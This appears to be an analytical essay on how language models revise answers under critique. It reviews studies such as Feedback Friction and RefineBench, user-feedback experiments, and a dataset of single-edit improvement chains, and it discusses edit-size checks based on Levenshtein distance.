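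| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The best models nearly always succeeded eventually, but they needed several attempts. After one revision, GPT-5.6 Sol had met the exact-length requirements in only about a third of cases, even though it was told exactly how many words to add or remove. For anyone who plans to revise once per comment, the results after one revision are more relevant than the final average. Exact word counts are unusually hard to meet, though, and few human critics ask for them. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the sentence rules in 96.5% of first drafts and in 99.8% of cases after one revision.

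Model size did not reliably predict performance. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that wrote the Nacho Daddy draft, did slightly better on average than the 70-billion-parameter version, which reached 72.6%.

To test whether a model might finish ahead only because its first drafts were closer to the target, the researchers had pairs of models revise identical drafts for 240 of the exact-length tasks. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, while Qwen3 14B, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B succeeded in between 12.9% and 33.8%. Starting from those three models' drafts, Llama succeeded in 81.2% to 85.4% of cases, while the models that had written them succeeded in 8.3% to 25.4%. So revising is partly a separate skill from drafting, and a model isn't necessarily the best reviser of its own work.

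In the experiment, the program always reported all the faults together, so the results don't show whether models would do better if they received one fault at a time. No one judged the quality of the writing either, so a model can reach 212 words by padding and the program will count it as a success.

### Too little, too much, and the same again

Word counts have one great advantage as a research tool, which is that the size of the request and the size of the edit are in the same unit. Let W(a_t) be the number of words in the current version and N the target. The requested change r and the actual change m are

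$$r = N - W(a_t), \qquad m = W(a_{t+1}) - W(a_t)$$

and the error that remains is r − m. Take a draft of 110 words with a target of 100, so that r = −10. A reviser that cuts four words has under-corrected and is still six over. One that cuts 25 has over-corrected and is now 15 short, further from the target than when it started.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* tests this by asking ten models to lengthen or shorten the same texts by between 1 and 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90.1% of the time, but 21.1% of its edits left the text further from the target length. Qwen3 8B made this error less often, in 14.2% of its edits, largely because half of its revisions left the word count unchanged. The larger Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. These patterns also appeared on new texts. Something similar may well happen with requests whose results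 can't be counted, such as "explain this more fully", but these experiments can't show it.

In most failed runs, the model resubmitted an earlier text exactly. This happened in 84.8% of the failed runs for exact length, 78.7% for required words and 90.2% for sentence rules. Depending on the kind of task, about half or more of the failed runs ended with the same text three times in a row, while the program kept reporting the same faults. Others cycled through two, three or four versions.

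Repetition also predicted later failure. Among exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, those with only repeats had odds of later success about 5% as high as those with none, after adjustment for how far the current text was from the target. Repetition may not cause the failure, since both may occur because the case is too hard for the model. When the team continued 144 failed runs of various kinds for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded.

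One possible cause of repetition is that the model sees all of its earlier attempts in the conversation and copies them. To test this, the researchers took runs in which a model had begun to repeat itself and deleted the earlier exchanges, keeping only the task, the current text and the current list of faults. On exact-length tasks, the share of runs in which the next revision was new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM-4. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse. A model that returns the same text twice is therefore probably stuck, and a clean prompt is worth trying but may not help.

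### Written explanations

Human critiques look more like a teacher's comments than a list of counts. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations on questions with known answers, including competition mathematics, science and trivia. When a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with a worked solution if one existed, and explained the mistake without giving the answer away. A filter masked the final answer in case the explanation included it. The first model then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

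The researchers tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. All five improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compared the results with a target accuracy, which they estimated a model would reach if it used all the feedback correctly. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models stopped 15–25% below the target. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gap was 3–8%.

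Detailed feedback still improved accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5% with explanations and about 86% without them. GPQA questions have four options, so even without explanations, a model that never returned to a rejected option would solve every question by its fourth attempt. The researchers found that models often kept choosing the same one or two options instead.

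Another model, o4-mini, classified the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. It attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures, depending on the subject and on whether Claude used extended reasoning, to resistance to clear and accurate feedback rather than to bad feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the classifications. But the example of resistance in the paper's appendix is doubtful. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answers wheat and cites the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The feedback advises it to review the historical timeline and find the crop that was really the catalyst, and it answers wheat again. The feedback is vague, and the answer key may be wrong, since the Green Revolution is commonly traced to Borlaug's wheat in Mexico. A model that accepted every correction would score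 better on this test but would also give up correct answers whenever a critic was mistaken.

The team looked for the cause of the levelling-off but mostly ruled out possible explanations. Models were no more resistant to feedback when their confidence was high or when the question concerned a famous subject, and different models got stuck on different questions. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already given helped, but didn't close the gap.

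### Checklists

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more favourable picture. It contains 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including essay questions from Korean universities and the California bar exam, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. GPT-4.1 marked every answer against its checklist. In "guided refinement", the model being tested was then told which items it had missed, while in "self-refinement" it was only asked to improve its answer if it could. An answer had to satisfy every item to pass, which is a strict standard, because a model that satisfied each of ten items 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 35% of the problems.

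| Model | First answer | After four revisions without feedback | After one revision with feedback | After four with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 43.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 30.1% |

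Revising without feedback barely helped. With feedback, most of the large models went from failing the great majority of problems to passing nearly all of them. Oddly, GPT-5 had one of the best scores on first answers but finished below the older o3-mini, which reached 98.2%. Llama 3.1 8B adjusted word counts well but did poorly on these problems, so a model that is good at one kind of revision may not be good at another.

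The models mainly lacked knowledge of what to fix. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist in the self-refinement setting, its final score rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. When they disclosed only half of the items, the models handled those well but mostly failed to fix the rest. Human critiques should therefore help, since they supply this knowledge, but a reviser is unlikely to find faults that the annotator left out.

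Differences in feedback, as well as in tasks and models, may explain why these models got close to 100% while those in *Feedback Friction* got stuck. Most checklists came from reference answers, so an item can state a point that the answer should contain, and the reviser only has to add it. *Feedback Friction* deliberately withheld the correct answer, so the model had to work it out. A comment such as "the reviewer found the tacos small, so say that" resembles a checklist item that states the missing point, while "check what you say about the tacos" is closer to the feedback in *Feedback Friction*.

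The checklist scores also somewhat overstate the quality of the revisions, because the same items were used for both feedback and scoring. Experts judged 96% of a sample of items appropriate, so the criticism was mostly sound. But a revision that satisfied all ten items would still pass even if it introduced an error that none of them covered.

### Comments from real users

Chatbot users often criticise the chatbot, usually in passing. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is both a request and a complaint about the previous answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such comments in two large collections of real conversations and asked whether they could be used to write better answers.

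They took 1,000 exchanges from each collection in which the user had been dissatisfied, and had a stronger model than the original chatbot produce two new answers. For one, it saw the question, the old answer and the user's comment. For the other, it saw only the question, which makes this a case of regeneration. A reward model then compared the answers, sometimes with the user's comment in view and sometimes without. These are the results for one of the collections, LMSYS:

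| Comparison | First answer wins, comment hidden | First answer wins, comment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using the comment, against answer from scratch | 19% | 48% |
| Answer using the comment, against old answer | 61% | 89% |
| Answer from scratch, against old answer | 86% | 81% |

When the reward model scored the answers without the user's comment, the answer written from scratch beat the one that used the comment about four times out of five. This doesn't show that feedback makes answers worse, because the answer that used the comment also started from a weaker model's draft and may have inherited its faults. The gap nearly vanished when the reward model's input included what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues then trained models with the content of the feedback, which helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

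A fairer comparison would let both revisers see the draft and give the comment to only one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) made this comparison in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, and measured separately whether the revision fixed the problem and whether a judge preferred it. They also made a dataset in which the criticism was sound by design. They took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a model plant one error in each, in four different ways. In one example, the model removed the condition "inactive" from a database command to delete inactive users, so the command would delete every user. The same model wrote a short, casual complaint like one a user might type.

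Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wasn't given the complaint when it compared two revisions. The remaining verdicts were ties.

| Reviser and data | Problem fixed without comment | Problem fixed with comment | Judge prefers revision without comment | Judge prefers revision with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
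| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real users | 70% | 89% | 55.4% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, real users | 26% | 53% | 51.8% | 35.0% |

In every row the comment helped the reviser fix the problem, but in three of the four the judge preferred the revision made without it. Some of these choices are legitimate, since the judge can reasonably choose the more polished revision when both fix the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at the cases in which only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem. The judge chose the corrected answer in only 54.6% of the 205 such cases for Gemini 3 Flash on planted errors, compared with 80.8% for Qwen3-8B. They attribute the difference to the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often missing the same errors that the closely related Gemini 3 Flash misses without help. Revisions made without a comment also contained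 more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favored.

The two studies differ mainly in how they interpret their results. In both, when a strong model does the rewriting, a model judge that isn't shown the user's complaint tends to prefer an answer made without it. Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal for learning, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues attributed the result mostly to the judge.

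The second explanation is convincing for planted errors, because the complaint is almost always justified and leaving the error in is a serious fault. It is less convincing for real users. When people checked the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had dealt with the feedback, they agreed with the verdicts with a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real conversations. A real complaint may also be wrong, in which case the judge could be right to reject a revision that follows it. And many reasonable complaints concern only one person. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad. A model that sorted the comments classed only 48% as ones that would improve the answer for other people asking the same question. Neither study had people compare the finished answers, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues found too difficult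 for their annotators because the texts were long and on specialised subjects.

Anyone who turns critiques into training data should show the judge the critique when asking whether a revision is faithful to it. Without the critique, the judge will tend to reward fixes to faults it can detect on its own and polish it prefers.

### Checking a revision against its source

An answer that rests on a document offers a further means of checking, since the document can show whether a criticism is justified and whether the repair is accurate. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, set two conditions for a successful revision of a summary. First, it must agree with the source s better than the draft did:

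$$E(s, a_1) > E(s, a_0)$$

where E is a score for factual consistency. Second, it must keep the style, the structure and most of the content of the draft, which the researchers checked by counting the words that had changed and by reading examples. Without this second condition, a reviser could score well by deleting everything that might be wrong.

Their procedure has three steps. A small model called MiniCheck compares each sentence of the draft with the source and flags those that the source doesn't support. If it flags none, the draft stays as it is, so good drafts aren't revised needlessly. For each flagged sentence, a second model quotes the faulty span, explains the error and suggests a correction. A third model then revises the draft using all these comments, with an instruction to change as little as possible.

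On 267 short summaries of interview transcripts, a version built on Llama 3 produced revisions that were better than the draft in 17% of cases, equal in 82% and worse in 1%. A reviser given only a general instruction to improve consistency did better than the draft in 11% of cases. More than half of the drafts had no error to begin with, so many ties were to be expected. When GPT-4 wrote both the comments and the revisions, the separate checking step made no clear difference. The revisions were better than the draft in 21% of cases with the step and 25% without.

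On the Nacho Daddy draft, a method like this would work well for "and variety". The checker should flag the sentence before the revision and pass it afterward, and a count of changed words would show that little else had changed. The method would not help with the complaint that the point about toppings is thin. That sentence agrees with the restaurant review before and after the revision, so E stays the same whether or not the reviser adds the missing explanation. To check for omissions, someone has to turn the critique itself into a question, much like a checklist item, such as "Does the answer now explain why the toppings mattered?"

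Wadhwa and colleagues considered having the reviser handle one flagged sentence at a time, but gave it all the comments together so that it could fit the edits to one another and produce a coherent text. Their concern about piecemeal revision is reasonable, but with all the edits made together, nobody can tell from the revised summary's score which edit raised or lowered it.

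## Improvement chains made of single edits

Wadhwa and colleagues' reviser revised every flagged sentence in one pass. The alternative is to repair one fault at a time, writing out a new version of the answer after each repair and starting the next from it. Five repairs give six versions, including the original, and a reader can see what each repair did by comparing the versions before and after it. CH-Wang and colleagues built a dataset of such sequences and trained a model on pairs of neighbouring versions.

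### Definitions

A single edit is a revision that answers exactly one point of the critique and makes only the further changes which that requires. An improvement chain is a series of versions a0, a1, ..., a\*, each made from the one before by a single edit. If c_i is the point that step i answers, then

$$a_i \sim \rho(\,\cdot \mid I, s, a_{i-1}, c_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

with the reviser ρ, the instruction I and the source s as before. Every step starts from the latest version, so the final one, a\* = a_n, contains all the repairs. A revision that answers several points at once, or adds changes nobody asked for, is a multi-edit step.

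Researchers had already studied texts as series of versions. Reid and Neubig (2022), in *Learning to Model Editing Processes*, collected 2.5 million successive revisions of Wikipedia pages and trained a model to predict each revision from the ones before. On average, a revision left 82% of the tokens unchanged. But people often save a page when they have finished editing rather than after each correction, so one revision may fix a date, add a paragraph and delete a sentence. Older datasets of "atomic" edits contained much smaller changes, usually within a sentence, but no history. An improvement chain is a history of edits as small as these.

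CH-Wang and colleagues use a more mechanical rule than the definition above, requiring each step to address exactly one span that an annotator disliked. In simple cases, the rule and the definition are equivalent.

### The answers and the marks

The dataset starts from Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers on AI. For each document, GPT-4.1 wrote five demanding questions that might have led a search system to retrieve it. One question, inspired by a single restaurant review, asks for a staff training programme that balances "sass" with professionalism. Questions like this have no single right answer, and readers can easily like one part of a long response and dislike another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question twice with the document in its prompt.

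In a pilot study, three annotators marked spans in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into a checklist with 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. Five of the reasons for disliking concern content (for example, that a statement is false or adds nothing), two concern misuse of the source, and five concern style. The other seven include "lacks depth or useful detail", one-sidedness and plain disagreement. Annotators can also write in their own reasons.

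Four new annotators then compared pairs of answers. They highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons for each highlight, and then chose the better answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published totals.

| Source | Answers | Liked spans | Disliked spans | Disliked spans per answer | Words per marked span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 86 | 45 | 397 | 4.6 | 81 |
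| News articles | 81 | 49 | 379 | 4.7 | 72 |
| Wikipedia pages | 67 | 24 | 334 | 5.0 | 78 |
| AI papers | 43 | 27 | 193 | 4.5 | 86 |
| All | 277 | 145 | 1,303 | 4.7 | 79 |

The spans in the last column are surprisingly long. They average 79 words, closer to a paragraph than a phrase, even though the guidelines asked annotators to mark whatever would let another person see the problem as quickly as possible. Marking only "and variety" in the Nacho Daddy draft would be unusually precise. A "single edit" in this dataset can therefore easily mean rewriting a whole paragraph.

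Annotators also ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per span. Sometimes one edit addresses them all, as when the reviser deletes a passage that is wordy, repetitive and off-topic. But a passage that is both factually wrong and short on detail needs a correction and an addition, so limiting each step to one span still allows it to address more than one point.

The reviser receives the annotator's reasons as one stock sentence for each ticked box, plus anything the annotator typed. The reviser can tell from "it lacks depth or useful detail" what kind of fault the annotator saw, but not which detail was missing. These stock sentences are more like the hints in *Feedback Friction* than the checklist items in *RefineBench*, many of which state the missing point outright.

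### What the marks cost

A plain comparison took 419 seconds per pair of answers, and the full procedure took 455. Nobody could mark about ten spans and tick about 40 boxes, as the average annotator did, in the extra 36 seconds. So marking must have made the comparison quicker, unless the two conditions differed in some other way. CH-Wang and colleagues excluded unusually long and short times to reduce the effect of breaks, but they don't describe how they divided the annotators and answers between the conditions.

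To support the low figure, they cite Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. Four people classified film reviews as positive or negative, with and without highlighting the passages that justified their choice. Highlighting made three of them take 1.6 to 2.4 times as long, and the fourth 4.5 times as long. Zaidan and colleagues considered this a modest amount of extra time for 5 to 11 highlighted passages per review, and they expected the relative increase to be smaller when the main judgement was harder. Choosing between two long answers is harder than telling whether a critic liked a film, so an overhead well under 100% is plausible, but the 2007 study doesn't directly support one as low as 9%.

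In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers. The answers in that study were much shorter, and the annotators also had to correct them.

CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their procedure yields 10.4 preference pairs for each pair of answers, counting the comparison itself and 4.7 single edits to each answer. That comes to 44 seconds of human time per preference pair instead of 419. They warn against taking this count too seriously, because the different kinds of pair may not be equally useful for training.

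### Whether annotators agree

All four annotators marked the same 100 items so that the researchers could measure agreement. Agreement was moderate on which answer was better (kappa 0.47) and "negligible" on exact spans and their reasons. The paper gives no number for the spans.

CH-Wang and colleagues treat the variation in what annotators highlight as information about the breadth of human preferences rather than as noise. Nobody asked the annotators to mark every fault, so one person may leave a passage unmarked and still agree, if asked, that it is bad. Two people may also object to the same sentence but start the highlight at different words.

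That may be right, but they never tested it. The straightforward test would be to show annotators one another's marks and ask whether they agree. Without that, we can't tell from the data whether four careful readers noticed different real faults or four tired ones highlighted more or less at random.

Exact matching is also stricter than necessary. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, agreement on exact boundaries was low too, but annotators agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained a factual error. Zaidan and colleagues counted two marks as agreeing if they overlapped at all, and between 76% and 91% of each annotator's marks overlapped with a mark by at least one of the other three. Their annotators had an easier task, because they only had to find evidence for a verdict.

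A count of overlaps would be less informative for these answers. Annotators marked about 415 words per answer (words in overlapping spans are counted twice), and marks that cover so much text will often overlap by chance. A useful measure would have to correct for these chance overlaps.

Each improvement chain follows one annotator's opinion. Another annotator's marks on the same draft would produce different steps and a different final version. The paper doesn't specify whose marks the researchers used for the 100 items that all four annotators marked.

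### The revision prompt

The reviser is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that wrote the drafts. CH-Wang and colleagues give it a single prompt, and it writes the entire chain as one output. So the reviser has the whole critique from the beginning, not just the current point c_i, and can plan for later repairs but also make them too early.

The prompt contains the question, the source, the draft and the reasons. Numbered tags surround each marked span in the draft, and the list of reasons uses the same numbers. The researchers specify that each reason applies only to its own span.

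At each step, the reviser must address one disliked span and write out the whole answer again, including the parts that haven't changed. With 4.7 steps and answers of several hundred words, a typical chain probably runs to around 2,000 words, most of them copied. This copying is wasteful, and a mistake in one version will usually persist in all the later ones. But every version is a complete answer that a person can read or a developer can use for training.

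The reviser must also remove the tags around the span it has just repaired and keep all the others. Tags have to stay attached to the text because edits change word positions. Deleting "and variety" from "The reviewer values the quality and variety of the nachos" moves "nachos" from the tenth word to the eighth, so a note that the fault lies at word 10 would point past the end of the sentence.

*Causal Edit Serialization* (Robinson, 2026) avoids this problem by training models to write a list of operations, such as "delete words 6 to 7" or "insert this after word 10", which a separate program applies at the end. All the positions refer to the original text. This saves a great deal of copying, but an operation can't refer to words that an earlier one inserted, so the model can't correct its own insertions as it can in a chain.

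Next, the prompt permits changes to the surrounding text if coherence, flow or tone requires them. This corresponds to "further changes which that requires" in the definition, though "tone" is vague enough that a reviser could use it to justify rephrasing almost anything nearby.

Another instruction conflicts with the idea of a single edit. At every step, the reviser must check the answer for formatting errors, such as misnumbered lists, and fix any it finds. If the draft has a numbering mistake in its last section, a reviser that follows the prompt will correct it in the first step, while also repairing a span near the beginning.

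The answer should stay about the same length unless the feedback clearly calls for a different one. This discourages padding an answer to improve it, which is a risk because choosing the longest summary worked better than using the model judge in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment. But the reviser shouldn't cut so much that it fails to address the feedback, and it should put the annotator's complaint ahead of needless rewording.

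The prompt includes no instruction to preserve the passages the annotator liked, but the reviser might infer that it should, because it receives those passages with their tags and reasons.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which forbids the reviser to change anything that the critique doesn't explicitly order. If the critique identifies a factual mistake, the reviser may replace only that piece of information. It may not correct other errors, improve the style or add context, and it must recheck each change against the critique before responding. This protects better against unrequested changes, but it can leave the text contradicting itself.

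### A three-step chain

The paper's appendix includes the beginnings of the Nacho Daddy draft and its final version, but not the annotator's marks or the versions in between. The final version drops a sentence from the opening and the words "and variety", explains the point about toppings at more length, and introduces the dining trends in different words.

The example chain below repairs the first three of these places, but the critiques, the shortened wording and the intermediate versions are invented. Braces stand for the tags around a disliked span.

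| Version | Point 1: expectations | Point 2: toppings | Introduction to the trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | The reviewer values the quality {1: and variety} of the nachos. | The pile was large but thinly topped. {2: So the reviewer wants plenty of topping.} | {3: Comparing these expectations with dining trends, we can observe that:} |
| a1 | The reviewer values the quality of the nachos. | The pile was large but thinly topped. {2: So the reviewer wants plenty of topping.} | {3: Comparing these expectations with dining trends, we can observe that:} |
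| a2 | The reviewer values the quality of the nachos. | The pile was large but thinly topped. So the reviewer wants plenty of topping, because a chip with nothing on it is just a chip. | {3: Comparing these expectations with dining trends, we can observe that:} |
| a3 = a\* | The reviewer values the quality of the nachos. | The pile was large but thinly topped. So the reviewer wants plenty of topping, because a chip with nothing on it is just a chip. | Dining trends compare as follows: |

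The annotator ticked "misrepresents what the source actually says" for span 1, "lacks depth or useful detail" for span 2 and "too wordy" for span 3. Each row differs from the one above it in a single cell. Version a1 is better than the draft but still has two of its three faults. The rest of the answer, including the points about customization and value for money, stays the same throughout. Anyone who trains a model on a1 or a2 has to strip the remaining tags first.

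In the actual final version, two sentences totaling 51 words replace the old conclusion about toppings. According to the new text, much of the pleasure of nachos comes from well-covered chips, and a poor ratio makes the dish feel unsatisfying. These general remarks about nachos are only loosely connected to what this reviewer wrote. An annotator who ticks "lacks depth" can therefore get a longer answer that isn't much deeper.

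### Which fault comes first

CH-Wang and colleagues write that the edits run from left to right, so that a1 repairs the first disliked span in the text. However, the prompt requires the reviser to address the spans in numerical order, starting with 1, and a note in the appendix reads "Dislike IDs provided are randomized". If the numbers are random and the reviser follows them, the edits won't generally run from left to right. The paper doesn't reconcile the two descriptions.

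The order of the edits affects both the text and the training data. When the reviser works from left to right, the text before the current span is already final, so the reviser can fit each new passage to it. This suits arguments, where premises usually come before conclusions. But the first edit in every chain then falls near the start of the answer, so a model trained only on first edits would learn mostly about openings. Random order spreads the first edits over the whole answer, but the reviser may then repair a conclusion before the premise it depends on.

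Robinson also arranges operations from left to right. The order affects positions less there, because an early deletion doesn't shift the positions that later operations refer to.

### Measuring the size of an edit

A reviser, particularly a small one, may not follow the instructions. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore check each chain using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. These edits can be to characters, tokens or words.

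A program calculates the distance by filling in a table. Let d(i,j) be the distance between the first i words of the old text and the first j words of the new one. Turning i words into nothing takes i deletions, and turning nothing into j words takes j insertions, so d(i,0) = i and d(0,j) = j. All the other entries follow from their neighbours:

$$d(i,j) = \min\big\{\, d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+\delta_{ij} \,\big\}$$

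Here δ_ij is 0 if word i of the old text is the same as word j of the new one, and 1 otherwise. The three options correspond to deleting a word, inserting a word, and keeping or substituting one. This is the table for shortening "quality and variety of nachos" to "quality of nachos":

| | (nothing) | quality | of | nachos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| quality | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
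| and | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| variety | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| of | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| nachos | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The distance, in the bottom right corner, is 2 because two words were deleted. If we ignore punctuation and capitals, the second step of the illustrated chain has a distance of 11 and the third has 8. Since the three repairs don't overlap, the distance from a0 to a3 is the sum of the three distances, 21.

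If a chain fails the check, the researchers discard it and have the reviser produce a new one. A chain can fail, for instance, because a step contains several edits or rewrites separate parts of the text. The researchers don't report the threshold, the unit of measurement, the share of chains that failed or how many attempts it took. All 277 answers in the dataset have a complete chain, with 1,303 steps for 1,303 disliked spans. So either the reviser eventually succeeded on every answer, or the published totals leave out the answers on which it never did.

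The failure rate matters because one bad step makes the whole chain fail. If each step passed with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, a chain of five would pass 59% of the time. At 0.7 per step, it would pass 17% of the time. Answers with many faults need longer chains, so they would take the most attempts, and their surviving chains would be the most strongly selected for whatever the check favors, such as overly cautious edits.

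The distance alone also can't show whether a change is in one place. Deleting "and variety" gives a distance of 2 in words, but so does changing the tacos from small to "large" and, two points earlier, the ratio of toppings from poor to "fine". To tell these revisions apart, a program can trace back through the table to find which words changed, then count the separate stretches of changed text. It would find one stretch for the deletion and two for the substitutions. The researchers presumably did something similar, since they mention non-contiguous rewrites, but they describe the check only as a "heuristic".

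A limit on the distance is awkward to set when spans are so long, because one loose enough to let the reviser rewrite a 79-word paragraph also lets a short repair include several small changes elsewhere. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) could use a tight limit because its edits were corrections of fact. The system searches the web for evidence about each claim in a text, then checks the current version against one piece of evidence at a time. When they disagree, a model identifies the span that needs to change and rewrites the text. In one example, the text says a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes, and the system changes this to every two hours. The result is also a chain of edits, based on evidence instead of an annotator's marks.

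Gao and colleagues reject any edit with a distance of more than 50 characters or half the length of the original text. That leaves plenty of room for replacing "45 minutes". It would rule out the longer explanation of the toppings, which is exactly what the annotator in the illustration wanted. They also report how much of the original x survives in the final text y:

$$\mathrm{Pres}(x,y) = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(x,y)}{\mathrm{length}(x)},\; 0\Big)$$

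Lev is the Levenshtein distance in characters. Deleting " and variety", with its leading space, from a 2,000-character answer gives a distance of 12 and a score of 0.994. Changing "small" to "large" reverses the meaning but gives a distance of only 5 and a higher score, 0.9975. Gao and colleagues therefore multiply the score by 0 unless people judge that the revision fully preserves the original's intent.

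The structural check in CH-Wang and colleagues' procedure can catch a revision that changes too much, but not one that changes the right span without fixing the fault.

### Hard cases

Suppose the draft calls the restaurant "Taco Daddy" in five places. An annotator who marks one of them and comments that the name is wrong has made one point, so correcting all five is a single edit by the definition. But the structural check might reject that edit because the changes are scattered over the text. If the annotator marks all five, the prompt calls for five steps, and each of the four versions in between uses both names. Those versions are arguably worse than the draft, because the draft at least used one name consistently. More generally, CH-Wang and colleagues aren't sure that every step is an improvement, because an intermediate version may be inconsistent in its style or aims. For a repeated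 error, it makes more sense to treat the five marks as one point and correct the name everywhere in one step.

A false premise raises a similar difficulty. Point 4 of the draft might describe the tacos as large and conclude that the reviewer got good value. If the annotator marks "large" and the reviser changes only that word to "small", the conclusion no longer follows. The reviser has to change the conclusion too, and this still counts as a single edit because the correction made the conclusion wrong. A further change belongs to the same edit if the passage was acceptable before the correction and is wrong after it. Fixing a clumsy sentence in the next paragraph doesn't qualify, since the sentence was just as clumsy before. Under the strict prompt in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the reviser would leave the bad conclusion in place. If the annotator has also marked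 the conclusion, the first edit will already have fixed it, so two neighbouring versions may be identical apart from their tags.

Spans can also overlap. The guidelines encourage annotators to mark a passage as both liked and disliked if, for example, they like what it states but not how it is written. This suggests that the reviser should keep the content and change the wording, although the prompt does not explicitly include that instruction. Two disliked spans that partly overlap are harder to handle, because rewriting one replaces some of the other's words, and the reviser has to decide where the remaining tags go. If the rewrite has already fixed the shared part, the next step may have little left to fix. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* avoids the problem by not allowing error spans to overlap, and Robinson's system blocks overlapping operations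 automatically.

Some faults have no natural span. An annotator may think that the answer should begin with the dining trends, or that it never reaches a conclusion. The annotators could tick or write reasons for disliking an answer as a whole, but the revision prompt doesn't include those comments. Unless the annotator attaches the complaint to a passage, it won't affect the chain. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, annotators recorded missing information for the whole answer and marked the source sentences that contained it, which would give a reviser much more information.

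Even when the reviser knows about a structural fault, the Levenshtein distance overstates the size of the repair. Moving a 60-word paragraph to the top is one decision, but it can count as 60 deletions and 60 insertions. Robinson's list of operations includes a "move", so under that list the change is one edit. A check designed for chains could also count a move as one edit by looking for deleted passages that reappear elsewhere.

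Finally, two critiques may conflict. The checklist allows an annotator to mark one passage as too wordy and an overlapping passage as lacking detail. If the reviser handles these requests one at a time, one edit can cut an explanation and the next can restore it, so the result depends on their order. Each is a valid single edit that does what the annotator asked, but the chain as a whole doesn't improve the answer. It would be better to combine the two points before revising ("replace the general remarks with one specific detail") or to ask the annotator which matters more. CH-Wang and colleagues' procedure includes neither step.

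### Separate edits and repeated rewrites

A reviser could also make every repair to the original draft instead of building on the previous one. In symbols, the versions would be

$$b_i \sim \rho(\,\cdot \mid I, s, a_0, c_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

For the illustrated draft, b1 omits "and variety", b2 has the fuller explanation of the toppings, and b3 has the shorter introduction to the trends. Each still has the draft's two other faults. This method produces as many pairs as a chain does, and a mistake in b1 can't spread to b2. But none of the versions is a finished answer. Merging them is easy when the repairs are far apart, but may be impossible when they overlap or depend on one another.

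Zaidan and colleagues used separate edits of this kind long before chatbots. They made several versions of each film review, each with one highlighted piece of evidence deleted, and trained a classifier to classify the original more confidently than any of the altered versions. With 1,600 reviews, this raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Separate edits worked well there because nobody needed to read the altered reviews, and deleting one piece of praise doesn't affect whether another is convincing.

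In ordinary writing, edits seem to depend on earlier ones. Reid and Neubig found that their model predicted the next revision of a text better when it had access to previous revisions, which reduced perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 11.3%. These were natural revisions by people, which often continue unfinished work. Repairs to unrelated faults in a chatbot's answer may depend on one another much less.

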